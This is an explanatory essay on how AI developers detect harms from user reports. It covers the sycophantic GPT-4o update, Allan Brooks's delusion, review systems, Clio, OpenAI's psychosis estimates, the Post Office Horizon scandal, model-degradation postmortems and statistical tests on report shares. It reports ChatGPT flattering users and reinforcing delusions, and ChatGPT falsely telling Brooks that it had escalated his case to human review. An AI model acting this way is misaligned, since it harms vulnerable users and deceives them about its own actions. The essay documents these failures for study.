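Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that in March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received an influx of strange emails from people who were having incredible conversations with ChatGPT. The senders felt that it understood them better than any person had, and believed it was revealing deep truths about the universe. Altman forwarded the emails to a few senior colleagues and told them to find out what was happening. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, recalled that this put the new behaviour "on our radar".

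The senders were delighted, so strictly speaking their emails were not user reports, and a system that counted only complaints would have missed them. Many of the senders would presumably have given ChatGPT a thumbs-up. It took a human reader to see that the emails were alarming, and more so because several people had written similar ones.

The obvious next step was to find out how many other users were having such conversations. OpenAI had the conversations, but its investigations team was searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, material that exploited children. It was not yet searching for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The company therefore knew how many people used ChatGPT, but not how many of them were having such conversations.

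OpenAI could have known what to look for, because its staff had argued about a similar problem in 2020, when the companion app Replika was using the company's technology. After Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety or suicidal tendencies. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how OpenAI's model handled questions about suicide and eating disorders, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users had been foreseen.

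### The April update

To prepare the April update to GPT‑4o, OpenAI engineers made many candidates and kept the few that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares the results. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of a candidate that staff came to call HH and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the return rate had become an important measure inside the company.

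Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, was less impressed. Before a launch, experienced staff talk to the model at length in what the company calls a "vibe check". A member of the team told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH felt off because it did too much to keep the conversation going and praised users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy.

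OpenAI gives a milder account. It accepts that some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests, where some testers worried more about the change in tone and style. Both accounts may be right if the discussion on Slack never became a formal objection. Management went by the good test results despite some colleagues' unease, a decision OpenAI has since called wrong.

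The A/B test results were also less independent of the model's training than they looked. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped train HH, and the test then judged it by the same kind of ratings, by which of two answers people preferred, and by how much they used it. A model that has learned to please people will do well on these measures. OpenAI did not specifically test for sycophancy before a launch, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

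OpenAI began to release the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. People complained at once. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions more serious examples, in which ChatGPT supported outright delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI responded on Sunday night by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives along with a user's messages. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

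A weekend of public complaints led OpenAI to withdraw the update, which the tone team's doubts had not stopped. The complainers were OpenAI's most vocal users and may have been no more typical than the testers, but they could compare replies on social media, whereas each person in the A/B test judged only the replies he or she had received. A user might enjoy a chatbot's praise for a business plan until he or she learned that it had also praised a plan for a soggy cereal cafe. This sharing of replies was the closest the episode came to a consciousness-raising meeting, and it happened outside the company's own channels.

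The complaints revealed the fault but not its cause, which only OpenAI could investigate. On 29 April, the company first explained that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. Three days later, it added that the update had combined several changes, including the signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

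The withdrawal didn't remove the fault altogether. The restored version, which staff called GG, dated from late March, and OpenAI described it as more balanced. But Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Going back further would have undone improvements in maths, science and coding. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results looked good. It also promised to let some volunteers try models early and comment on them directly, which would give OpenAI users' reasons as well as their verdicts.

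### Allan Brooks tries to report a problem

ChatGPT was running on GG again when Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, fell into a delusion in May 2025. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that over about 300 hours, ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a powerful new mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. He broke free after around three weeks, with help from Google's Gemini, and then wanted OpenAI to fix the problem for other people.

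In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) reviews the full transcript of Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT, with Brooks's permission. Brooks told ChatGPT that somebody had to report this to OpenAI, and it answered that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now". When he asked whether that was true, it insisted that his distress had triggered an automatic alert and that it had raised another manually. A few hours later he asked for an update, and it told him that the conversation was awaiting human review as a high-severity incident.

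None of this was true. ChatGPT could not ask for a human review or see whether any automatic system had flagged the conversation. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and knew this, but he found the replies so convincing that he wrote to the company to check whether something had changed, and nothing had.

An imaginary reporting channel may be worse than none, because a person who thinks he has reported a problem has no reason to try again. Adler mentions another distressed user, who believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives. He died in April 2025 after provoking the police into shooting him.

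Brooks was suspicious enough to write to OpenAI's support team, and his report was very good. He described what ChatGPT had told him, including encouragement to build a tractor beam and advice to contact the US National Security Agency. He also reported a severe psychological impact, offered full transcripts and warned that other people might not get away in time. After some exchanges with an automated screener, he received a personal reply explaining how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered.

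Brooks asked whether anybody had read his email and requested escalation to the safety or legal team. The company replied with a general message about chatbots making things up and advised him to give bad answers a thumbs-down. He wrote a third time, attaching files of excerpts, and again got no response to the details. A thumbs-down would have recorded only that one reply was bad, but Brooks had a million words of evidence and was complaining about the combined effect of thousands of replies.

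Outsiders can't easily tell whether the staff misread his message or had no suitable place to send it. Judging by the first reply, someone, or some software, seems to have matched "ChatGPT changed how it behaved towards me" to a help article on personalisation. That would be an example of the nearly fitting category Falbo warned about. Adler sympathises with the staff, many of whom have no preparation for dealing with users in crisis, and notes that they get an enormous number of questions.

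The support team sometimes recognised a serious case. BBC's *I wanted ChatGPT to help me* tells how Svitlana complained about what ChatGPT had told her daughter Viktoria, who had been talking to it about suicide. The team replied that the messages were "absolutely unacceptable". Brooks's report was harder to sort than Svitlana's because she could point to particular messages that were plainly terrible, while each of ChatGPT's compliments to him might have looked harmless by itself.

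### Flagged conversations and the people who read them

OpenAI should have been able to notice Brooks's conversation without his report. Adler found that the company's own safety classifiers, which sort text into categories such as "over-validates the user", repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. Adler thinks the company was able to detect the problem, but he told Nolan that the signal "was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

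During 2025, OpenAI began to combine users' reports with other evidence. It had already carried out a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this does not show which caused which. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the study, the April update and users' accounts, both online and in emails, together led the company to conclude that a small share of vulnerable users could run into serious trouble. In August, OpenAI released GPT‑5, a less flattering default model. By the autumn it was also searching conversations for discussion of suicide and self-harm.

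OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that check text, images and audio as they come in, with human reviewers working alongside them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles flagged threats of violence. Trained reviewers read the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, give it low priority, ban the user, or pass the case on for a deeper investigation, which assesses the risk against structured criteria. If the investigators see an imminent and credible danger to other people, OpenAI tells the police. Banned users can appeal.

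All these outcomes concern what the user did or might do. The list has no obvious option for a reviewer who thinks the user is harmless but the model is behaving badly, although OpenAI adds that it improves its models in response to what it observes. Searching for dangerous users will find dangerous conversations, but it is an indirect way to find dangerous patterns in the model's behavior.

The last steps depend on judgement, and even a case that reaches senior staff can end in a disputed decision. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, describes a user who wrote about gun violence over several days. An automated system flagged the messages, and about a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the Canadian police. Management decided against it and blocked the account. Months later there was a deadly school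 shooting. A spokesperson said the activity had not met the company's threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm.

Most flags will never get such a discussion. In a hypothetical example, software checks 100 million conversations a day, and one in 10,000 involves a real crisis. The software catches 90% of the crises and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other conversations. Reviewers then receive about 9,000 real cases and 100,000 false alarms every day. If each reviewer can read 100 conversations a day carefully, the company needs nearly 1,100 reviewers working each day. With fewer, it has to either raise the threshold for flagging and miss more crises, or let the queue grow.

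OpenAI seems to have had far fewer human readers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that had to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and could not keep up with the disturbing ones. One of them, Sarah, used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living. A human reader may understand a conversation better than any classifier, but that doesn't help if she reads it after the crisis is over.

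OpenAI's alerts to parents are also supposed to rely on software and trained reviewers. The company introduced them in autumn 2025 for cases in which a teenager showed signs of acute distress. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that the alerts had not worked as promised.

OpenAI also has many more people reading chats to improve its models. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) used leaked documents to show that the company was hiring hundreds of contractors to rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies to real users. Part of their work was to make the model less sycophantic. They could see whole conversations but not usernames, and although OpenAI tried to remove personal details first, some got through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models. Unlike the safety reviewers, these contractors judge the model,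 and because they read chats that nobody has complained about, they can notice problems that users miss. But they see only the conversation, so a contractor who reads a confident answer about a tax deadline will not learn that the user later had to pay a fine.

### Clio

Nearly all these routes depend on a user who reports something or on someone who decided in advance what to search for. Anthropic designed Clio to need neither. Alex Tamkin and colleagues at the company described it in December 2024 as a way to learn what people use Claude for without staff reading their chats. It works in four steps.

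1. Claude goes through a large sample of conversations and writes a short description of each, such as what the user wanted, leaving out names and other private details.
2. Software converts each description into a list of numbers, in such a way that similar meanings get similar numbers, and then gathers similar descriptions into groups.
3. Claude writes a title and a summary for each group. Clio drops groups that come from too few people, since these might identify someone.
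4. Claude arranges the groups under broader headings, and analysts look through them to see what each contains and how large it is.

To check the method, the researchers made up nearly 20,000 conversations on known topics, and Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. On real data, it found a network of accounts using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, and the abuse became visible only when Clio analyzed them together. This is much like aggregating user reports, except that Clio worked from conversations nobody had reported.

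Unlike a collection of complaints, Clio's groups include contented users. Anthropic also knows how many conversations it sampled, so it can calculate, for example, that 3% of them are about tax deadlines. That figure doesn't depend on which users chose to write in.

However, Clio analyzes only what is in the chat. It could show that many people ask about deadlines without showing that 8% of the answers are wrong, if the errors went unnoticed at the time. The user who gets a fine in May learns of the error only after the chat has ended. Clio could also group a conversation like Brooks's with many ordinary ones about mathematics, unless an analyst had asked Claude to look for signs of delusion. And because Clio drops small groups to protect privacy, it will sometimes miss a rare harm. Complaints and Clio are therefore most informative together, because complaints suggest what to look for and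 Clio's sample shows how common such conversations are.

### What the companies publish

Outsiders can see little of how AI developers collect and sort users' reports. OpenAI publishes detailed accounts of people who misuse its products, but nothing as detailed about people who write in to say that ChatGPT has harmed them. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), for example, describes a cluster of accounts, probably run from China, whose operators posed as Americans and wrote posts against new data centres in the United States. The company names the campaign, explains how it worked and discusses who was likely behind it.

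OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) comes closest. It estimates how many users show signs of distress, but it draws on conversations rather than reports. Georgetown Law (2025) objected that the company had not described its method in detail or committed to regular updates, and that it had warned that later figures might not be comparable. Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, expects companies to be "more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company". This is a reason for caution about the figures OpenAI chooses to release, though less so about the European figures, whose format the law prescribes.

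Those European figures cover alleged violations by content. They leave out most of what is needed to judge how well a developer listens to users: how many people told support that the product had harmed them, how many of those messages a person read, how many reached a team that could change the model, and how many led to a change. Anthropic and Google do not appear to publish such numbers either. Even OpenAI's unusually frank account of the April update doesn't include the number of complaints, so nobody outside the company can tell how many similar ones it had received before Brooks's email.

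## When a developer may treat a report as an isolated incident

OpenAI's support staff could not have investigated every message that arrived alongside Allan Brooks's, and many complaints need no investigation. But a company that treats a report as isolated is claiming that other users are not having the same trouble for the same reason. To establish that, someone has to find out how the system behaves for those users, which a closer reading of the report can't reveal.

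A company can usually offer one of four reasons for treating a report as an isolated incident: its engineers could not reproduce the failure, the model's answers vary by chance, the user provoked the failure or was already vulnerable, or the failure is very rare. Each is sometimes a good reason.

### Reasons for closing a report

When an engineer resends a user's prompt and gets a good answer, how much that tells her depends on how often the failure occurs. If a fault spoils 1% of answers, 20 tries will miss it about 82% of the time, and she would need about 300 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Her tries also have to match the user's conditions. If the fault appears only after an hour's pause, testing fresh sessions won't reveal it. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) describes a minority of chatbot users who drift toward delusions over days or weeks, rarely with a single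 tipping point, and no single prompt can reproduce that. An engineer has good reason to close the report if she has matched the user's version, settings and conversation history and has tried often enough, but not if she has only tried twice on her own laptop.

Bad answers reach users by chance, but their frequency depends on the model and the machines that run it. The invented tax chatbot got 2% of deadlines wrong before its fault and 8% afterwards, and in both months the wrong ones went to users at random. Staff can attribute a report to chance if they know the usual rate and have checked that it hasn't risen. Even then, the report is an example of a failure that the company already knows about and has decided to accept, so it isn't strictly isolated.

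A developer can reasonably blame the prompt when the user asked for what he got. Someone who tells a chatbot to play a cruel villain has little reason to complain that it was cruel, provided that the chatbot isn't cruel to people who don't ask for it. The prompt is a much weaker explanation when the user typed something that thousands of other people type.

A user's vulnerability helps explain why he came to harm, but not why the chatbot wrote what it did. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that users' vulnerabilities and habits interact with features of the chatbot, such as sycophancy, to produce delusional ideas. If they are right, the user's condition and the chatbot's behaviour are both causes, and the developer can change only the chatbot. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated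 by a chatbot*, report the case of a man in his 30s whose mania was set off by a substance. The chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice, which the substance does not explain.

A developer can separate the two causes by keeping the conversation the same and changing the model. In 2025, OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists compare replies from different models in difficult mental-health conversations. They found 39% fewer undesirable replies from the new GPT‑5 than from GPT‑4o. The clinicians agreed only 71–77% of the time, so the exact figure is uncertain, but a difference that large is hard to attribute to the users.

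A developer has good reason to deal with other problems before a rare one, but a failure's rarity doesn't show whether the few cases share a cause. How rare it looks also depends on whether the company counts requests or users. In the worst hour of the server fault in August 2025, 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 went to the wrong machines. But Anthropic found that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misdirected during the whole episode, because most people send many messages.

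### The 0.07% estimate

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania (extreme, prolonged excitement). It estimated that 0.01% of messages contained such signs.

OpenAI first wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like and had outside clinicians review its definitions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its safety team then analysed a statistical sample of conversations that took place after GPT‑5's release in August. Because the team sampled conversations instead of counting complaints, the estimate did not depend on which users chose to complain.

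The estimate is still uncertain. OpenAI warned that the conversations were so rare that small differences in method could change the figures a good deal, and that it had to accept some false alarms to detect a useful share of the real cases. If a detector wrongly flagged just one in a thousand ordinary users, the false alarms alone would come to 0.1%, more than the whole estimate. The company did not say whether it had corrected for false alarms. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) recommend "a healthy uncertainty" about any proportion that comes from software labelling chats.

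OpenAI published percentages but no head count. It had 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is 560,000 people. *AI in Psychotherapy* (2026) applied the same percentage to 900 million users and got 630,000. For the 1.2 billion users OpenAI announced in September 2026, the figure would be 840,000, assuming the rate has stayed the same even though the models and the users have changed. OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer rate.

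Clinicians objected that the percentage could make the problem seem small. Jason Nagata, who studies young adults' use of technology at the University of California, San Francisco, said in a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline that among hundreds of millions of users, 0.07% "can be quite a few people". Altman wrote that serious problems could arise for "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company might be understating the risk, since studies suggested that 5% to 15% of the population could be prone to delusional thinking.

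These numbers are compatible because the clinicians were estimating how many people might be susceptible, and OpenAI how many showed signs in one week. We can't work out the yearly share from the weekly figure alone. It would be 0.07% if the same people showed signs every week, and about 3.6% if different people did each week.

The percentage also doesn't show whether ChatGPT made anybody ill. Some people become psychotic or manic whatever they do, and some of them use ChatGPT. Perhaps all 560,000 would have shown the same signs without it. Or perhaps 0.06% of users would have shown them anyway and ChatGPT was responsible for the other 0.01%, which would be 80,000 people in a week. The total is the same in both cases. The count also depends only on the signs a user shows, so it includes a man whom ChatGPT persuaded to see a doctor as well as one whose delusions ChatGPT encouraged.

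To learn about cause, researchers would need to compare chatbot users with, for instance, similar people who don't use chatbots, or with the same people before they started. Nobody has published such a comparison on that scale. Moore and colleagues read the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and found that the chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages. That is a reason to doubt that the 19 cases were unrelated, but without logs from people who came to no harm, it doesn't show that sycophancy caused the harm.

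A newer figure comes from *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), which searched the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville between December 2022 and April 2026. It found 28 patients (0.013%) whose chatbot use had apparently made their psychosis worse. Twenty-five had a history of psychiatric medication, so "already vulnerable" would describe nearly all of them, yet 17 were having their first psychotic episode. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and set off new ones in three.

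Bergson and colleagues say that their design cannot establish causation. It also misses patients whose clinicians did not record their chatbot use. They suggest that their percentage agrees with OpenAI's, but the comparison seems weak because theirs is a share of patients over more than three years and OpenAI's is a share of all users in one week. The most useful result may be the number of first episodes. These records give a company reason to check any assumption that such users were ill long before they opened the app.

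### The Post Office and Horizon

The British Post Office could compare reports from all its sub-postmasters, who ran local branches under contract, but it left each person who reported a problem believing that nobody else had. In 1999 it began installing Horizon, the system sub-postmasters used to keep their accounts. Horizon sometimes showed a shortfall when no money was missing, and the Post Office required the sub-postmaster to make up the difference. Horizon was ordinary accounting software, not AI, and its errors came from bugs rather than randomness.

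The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's findings (2025) establishes that some employees of the supplier, Fujitsu, knew before the launch that Horizon could produce false losses. Sub-postmasters began complaining almost as soon as it was in use and never stopped. The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, concluded that for practical purposes the Post Office still "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" throughout the life of Horizon's first version.

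Martin Griffiths ran a Post Office branch in Ellesmere Port for years without difficulty, until shortfalls began to mount in about 2009. Over the next four years he asked the Post Office's helpdesk for help. His family say he was made to feel that he was the only person with the problem, and the inquiry heard the same from many other callers. By the time his sister told him that other people had unexplained shortfalls too, he was too depressed to respond. He took his own life in 2013. Another sub-postmaster, Jacqueline McDonald, had 256 recorded calls with the helpdesk about transactions and balancing before auditors suspended her. She says she got no meaningful help, and she later went to prison.

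The Post Office did not challenge this evidence at the inquiry, and Williams has so far made no findings about exactly what happened in each case. The helpdesk staff may not all have used the words "you are the only one". But anyone who came away believing that was mistaken, because other branches were complaining the whole time.

The Post Office blamed shortfalls on mistakes or theft by the sub-postmaster. The inquiry accepts that some shortfalls did come from errors in the branch, and a single unexplained loss of a few thousand pounds looks much the same whether the cause is a bug, a careless assistant or a thief. As with the housework, the explanations predict different things about other people. If carelessness and theft caused every shortfall, we would not expect honest people with years of balanced books to develop shortfalls after a change of software. Damian Owen, a branch manager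 near Bangor, maintained that his accounts balanced when the Post Office installed a new version of Horizon, and that an audit within a few weeks showed about £25,000 missing.

One such story proves little, but the Post Office could have looked for others by comparing branches before and after each change and asking Fujitsu to check disputed shortfalls against known bugs. It had strong reason to do so, because its demands for money and its prosecutions both relied on Horizon's figures. About 1,000 people across the United Kingdom were convicted in cases that used those figures, and about 10,000 are now eligible for the compensation schemes. The sub-postmasters formed an alliance in 2009, and about 555 of them later sued the Post Office together. In 2019, the judge accepted their main arguments.

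### Complaints about Claude

Anthropic began investigating its users' complaints in late August 2025 because they persisted and were becoming more frequent. Its report, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, gives several reasons why the company's tests had missed the faults that users were noticing.

Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a test that marks only the final result can record a pass. The scores were also noisy. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of 500 test questions right, but a fault affects 16% of requests and the model gets only 70% of those right. Its overall score drops to 78.4%, a loss of eight questions, and chance alone often moves the score by that much. A programmer whose session kept going to the wrong server would have noticed a much larger drop than 1.6 points.

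The three faults also produced different symptoms. One misdirected requests, another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions or obvious errors into computer code, and the third sometimes made the software drop the most likely next word from consideration. Together, the complaints looked like random, inconsistent decline. Pooling reports can hide a fault as well as reveal one if staff combine complaints with different causes and look only at the total.

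The dropped-word fault was especially hard to catch. It could appear or disappear depending on which operations had run just before and whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. An earlier workaround had also hidden the fault until Anthropic removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the underlying problem.

The complaints about Claude Code in the spring of 2026 had a similar mixture of causes. According to Anthropic, one was a deliberate trade-off. In March the company lowered the amount of reasoning the tool did by default, because long reasoning could make it appear frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits, but users found the tool less intelligent, and the company reversed the change in April. Another cause was the bug that made the tool lose track of its earlier reasoning. Anthropic believes the same bug also led to separate complaints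 that people were reaching their usage limits too quickly. Staff sorting reports by subject would have filed those complaints separately from the ones about forgetfulness.

### Complaints that measurement did not confirm

Even when many people complain at once, they can be mistaken, or right about their experience but wrong about its cause. In late 2023, users complained that GPT‑4 had grown lazy. OpenAI replied that December that it had not updated the model since 11 November and had not made it lazy on purpose. If so, a user who thought the model had deteriorated in the past week was probably noticing something else. He might have been setting harder tasks, or he might have read that GPT‑4 was lazy and started to notice short answers he would once have ignored.

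OpenAI did not rule out a real decline, however. In posts quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, it added that only some prompts might be affected and that customers and employees could take a long time to notice. It also said, as CIO Dive reported, that separate training runs on the same data could produce models that differed noticeably in personality and in how often they refused requests. The November version could therefore have been lazier than the one before it, and users could have taken a few weeks to notice. In February 2024, Altman announced that after an update GPT‑4 "should now be much less lazy" (Fortune, 2024). He evidently thought there was something to improve, but none of these statements included a measurement from before and after, so the complaint remained unconfirmed but could still have been true.

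OpenAI investigated a later wave of complaints much more thoroughly. In the autumn of 2025, users of Codex, its tool for programmers, said that it was getting worse. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, written with the Codex team, Tibo (2025) reports that a group of engineers spent a week thinking up possible causes and testing them one at a time. They found no single large fault that could explain a steady decline. For example, users had said that tasks were taking much longer, but the measured delays had fallen overall.

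The users' complaints had some basis. In some sessions they had sent in, the model was retrying tasks and waiting longer each time. A separate bug, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, could make Codex switch languages in the middle of an answer. Users were also running longer sessions, so Codex more often had to summarise the conversation and start again from the summary, and tests confirmed that its work got worse each time it did. A programmer whose sessions grew longer between August and October would have had worse results even if the model had not changed.

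Even that investigation missed a fault, which Fitch, an outside user, describes in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. OpenAI had shipped the fault on 1 October, four weeks before the team published its findings. Codex was withholding some of the user's settings from the programs it started, and these fell back on other ways of working without an obvious error message. Fitch found that this happened only in the public version and only on computers set up in certain ways. He reported the cause in January 2026, with measurements and instructions for reproducing it, and OpenAI had a fix the next day.

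Sometimes a company confirms a complaint without explaining it. In 2026, users complained on OpenAI's forum in a thread titled *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*. A reply thanked them and said a recent fix had dealt with the issue, but it didn't describe the issue, so they couldn't tell whether they had all had the same problem.

### Checks that told real faults from false alarms

The simplest check was to have employees use the same product as customers, but this is not always enough. Two unrelated experiments at first made the forgetfulness bug hard for Anthropic to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how the tool displayed its reasoning. The display change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the versions built for customers. Anthropic has since promised that more of its employees will use the exact public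 version. During the Codex investigation, OpenAI moved all its staff to the customers' setup and removed more than 60 optional settings that might have made Codex behave differently for different people.

Engineers also looked at what the affected users had in common. OpenAI changed the feedback command in Codex so that it could trace a reported conversation to the machine that produced it. It also tested each type of hardware separately and checked whether users came back after being served by it. Some older machines did slightly worse on the tests, a difference that an average across all machines might have hidden. The figures on returning users partly matched these results, and the company stopped using those machines.

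In April 2026, Anthropic told Claude Code to keep its final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of testing beforehand had found no harm. Several things had changed at once, so after the complaints, engineers removed lines from the standing instructions one at a time and ran a wider range of tests. One test showed that the new wording had lowered the score by 3%, a drop the earlier tests had been too narrow to detect.

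Users helped most when they sent something an engineer could try. Anthropic said it was able to find and fix the faults in Claude Code thanks to people who reported problems through its feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples online. A company may start investigating after a thousand messages saying that the tool feels worse, but it may be able to locate the fault from a single message that includes the prompt, the version and the time.

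A developer can sometimes act before it finds the cause. After the dropped-word fault appeared in one of its smaller models, Anthropic noticed complaints about an older model, Opus 3, that matched the fault, and withdrew the change from that model. It tried at length to reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 and could not, but withdrew the change there too as a precaution.

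## How separate reports can be counted and tested as evidence

Anthropic began looking for its server faults in August 2025 because complaints persisted and became more frequent. But it isn't obvious how many complaints should prompt a company to investigate, and a rising total may only mean more users. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a test based on who sends the reports instead of the total. If members of one group send far more than their share, the system may be harming them more often than it harms others. Jessica Dai, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, also led the broader proposal for standing reporting mechanisms and two studies of what users write.

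### From a share of reports to a rate of harm

Suppose self-employed people make up 10% of the tax chatbot's users (p) but send 25% of the reports about wrong deadlines (q). The test checks whether q is greater than β × p, where whoever runs the test chooses the factor β (beta). If β is 2, the test checks whether self-employed users send more than 20% of these reports.

They may do so because the chatbot fails them more often, or because they are more willing to report a failure. A short derivation connects the two explanations.

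1. The average self-employed user sends q/p times as many reports as the average user. Here that is 0.25/0.10, or 2.5 times as many.
2. For any set of people, reports per person equal harms per person multiplied by reports per harm.
3. Dividing the group's figures by everyone's gives q/p = relative risk × relative reporting. Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate, and relative reporting is its number of reports per harm divided by the average number.
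4. If q/p is at least β and relative reporting is at most b, the relative risk must be at least β/b.

In Dai and colleagues' example, b is 1.25, so no group makes more than 1.25 times the average number of reports per harm. A group that the test flags at β = 1.75 then has a relative risk of at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, which means its members suffer the harm at least 40% more often than average.

Suppose b is 1.5 for the self-employed. Their relative risk is then at least 2.5/1.5, or about 1.67. For example, suppose the chatbot has 100,000 users and misleads 4,000 of them, who send 400 reports, or 10 for every 100 people misled. The 10,000 self-employed users send 100 of those reports. If they send 15 for every 100 people misled, about 667 of them were misled. That is 6.7% of the group, compared with 4% of all users.

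The answer depends heavily on b, which nobody can work out from the reports alone. If self-employed users were 2.5 times as likely as other users to report being misled, the same 100 reports would mean 400 misled people, or 4%, the same rate as everyone else. "Reports per harm" also includes mistaken reports, so a group that often blames the chatbot for its own errors will have a high figure.

A flag can be evidence of unequal harm, but the guarantee does not make the absence of a flag evidence of equal treatment. If a group suffers twice the average harm but is half as likely to report harm when it occurs, its share of the reports will equal its share of the users, and the test will not flag it.

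### Checking after every report

Reports arrive one at a time, and a company would like to know about a problem as soon as the evidence is good enough. It can't simply repeat an ordinary statistical test after each report, because each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 14% with five evenly spaced tests of the growing data and about 25% with twenty. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026) illustrates the problem with an analyst who repeats a 5% test after every observation and stops at the first positive result. An analyst who keeps testing this way will eventually get a positive result, even if there is nothing to find.

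Dai and colleagues offer two ways round this. The simpler one counts the reports from the group and flags it when the count passes a threshold that rises with the total. After t reports, the threshold is

t × β × p + C × √(2.07 × t × ln(k × (2 + log₂ t)² / α))

The first part is the number of reports the group would send if its share of reports were exactly β times its share of users. The second is an allowance for chance, which depends on α (alpha), the acceptable probability of ever raising a false alarm. It also depends on k, the number of groups under test, because testing more groups creates more opportunities for a false alarm. Setting C at ½ gives a strict counting test, whose guarantee holds however few reports there are. A smaller value, √(βp(1 − βp)), gives a quicker test, but its guarantee is only approximate until many reports have come in. Dai and colleagues therefore required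 a minimum number of reports before the quicker test could raise an alarm.

In the tax example, with one group, β = 2 and α = 5%, the strict test flags the self-employed after 400 reports only if they have sent at least 120 of them, which is 80 plus an allowance of 40 for luck. They have sent 100, so the test does not flag them. If they keep sending a quarter of the reports, they will have sent 1,000 of the first 4,000, which is above the threshold of about 931, and the test will have flagged them. The calculation that gave a relative risk of 1.67 treated the 25% share as exact. A test that allows for luck can establish only that the share is above 20%, which with b = 1.5 means a relative risk of at least 1.33.

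The second method imagines a gambler who starts with £1 and bets that the next report will come from the group. After each report, the gambler's money changes as follows:

new money = old money × (1 + λ × (x − βp))

Here x is 1 if the report came from the group and 0 if it didn't, and λ (lambda) is the size of the bet, which the gambler must fix before seeing the report. With βp = 0.2 and λ = 0.5, a report from the group multiplies the money by 1.4 and any other report multiplies it by 0.9. If the group really sends 20% of the reports, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. If it sends less, the gambler can expect to lose.

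A gambler in a game like this may get lucky, but by a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance of ever turning £1 into £20 is at most 1 in 20, even if the game never ends. The test therefore flags a group when the money reaches 1/α, or k/α if there are k groups. If the group's true share of reports is 40%, the £1 typically grows to £20 after about 42 reports. The published version also adjusts λ, betting more after reports from the group and less after others. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) notes that such methods reduce the problem of p-hacking, in which analysts keep trying until a result looks significant.

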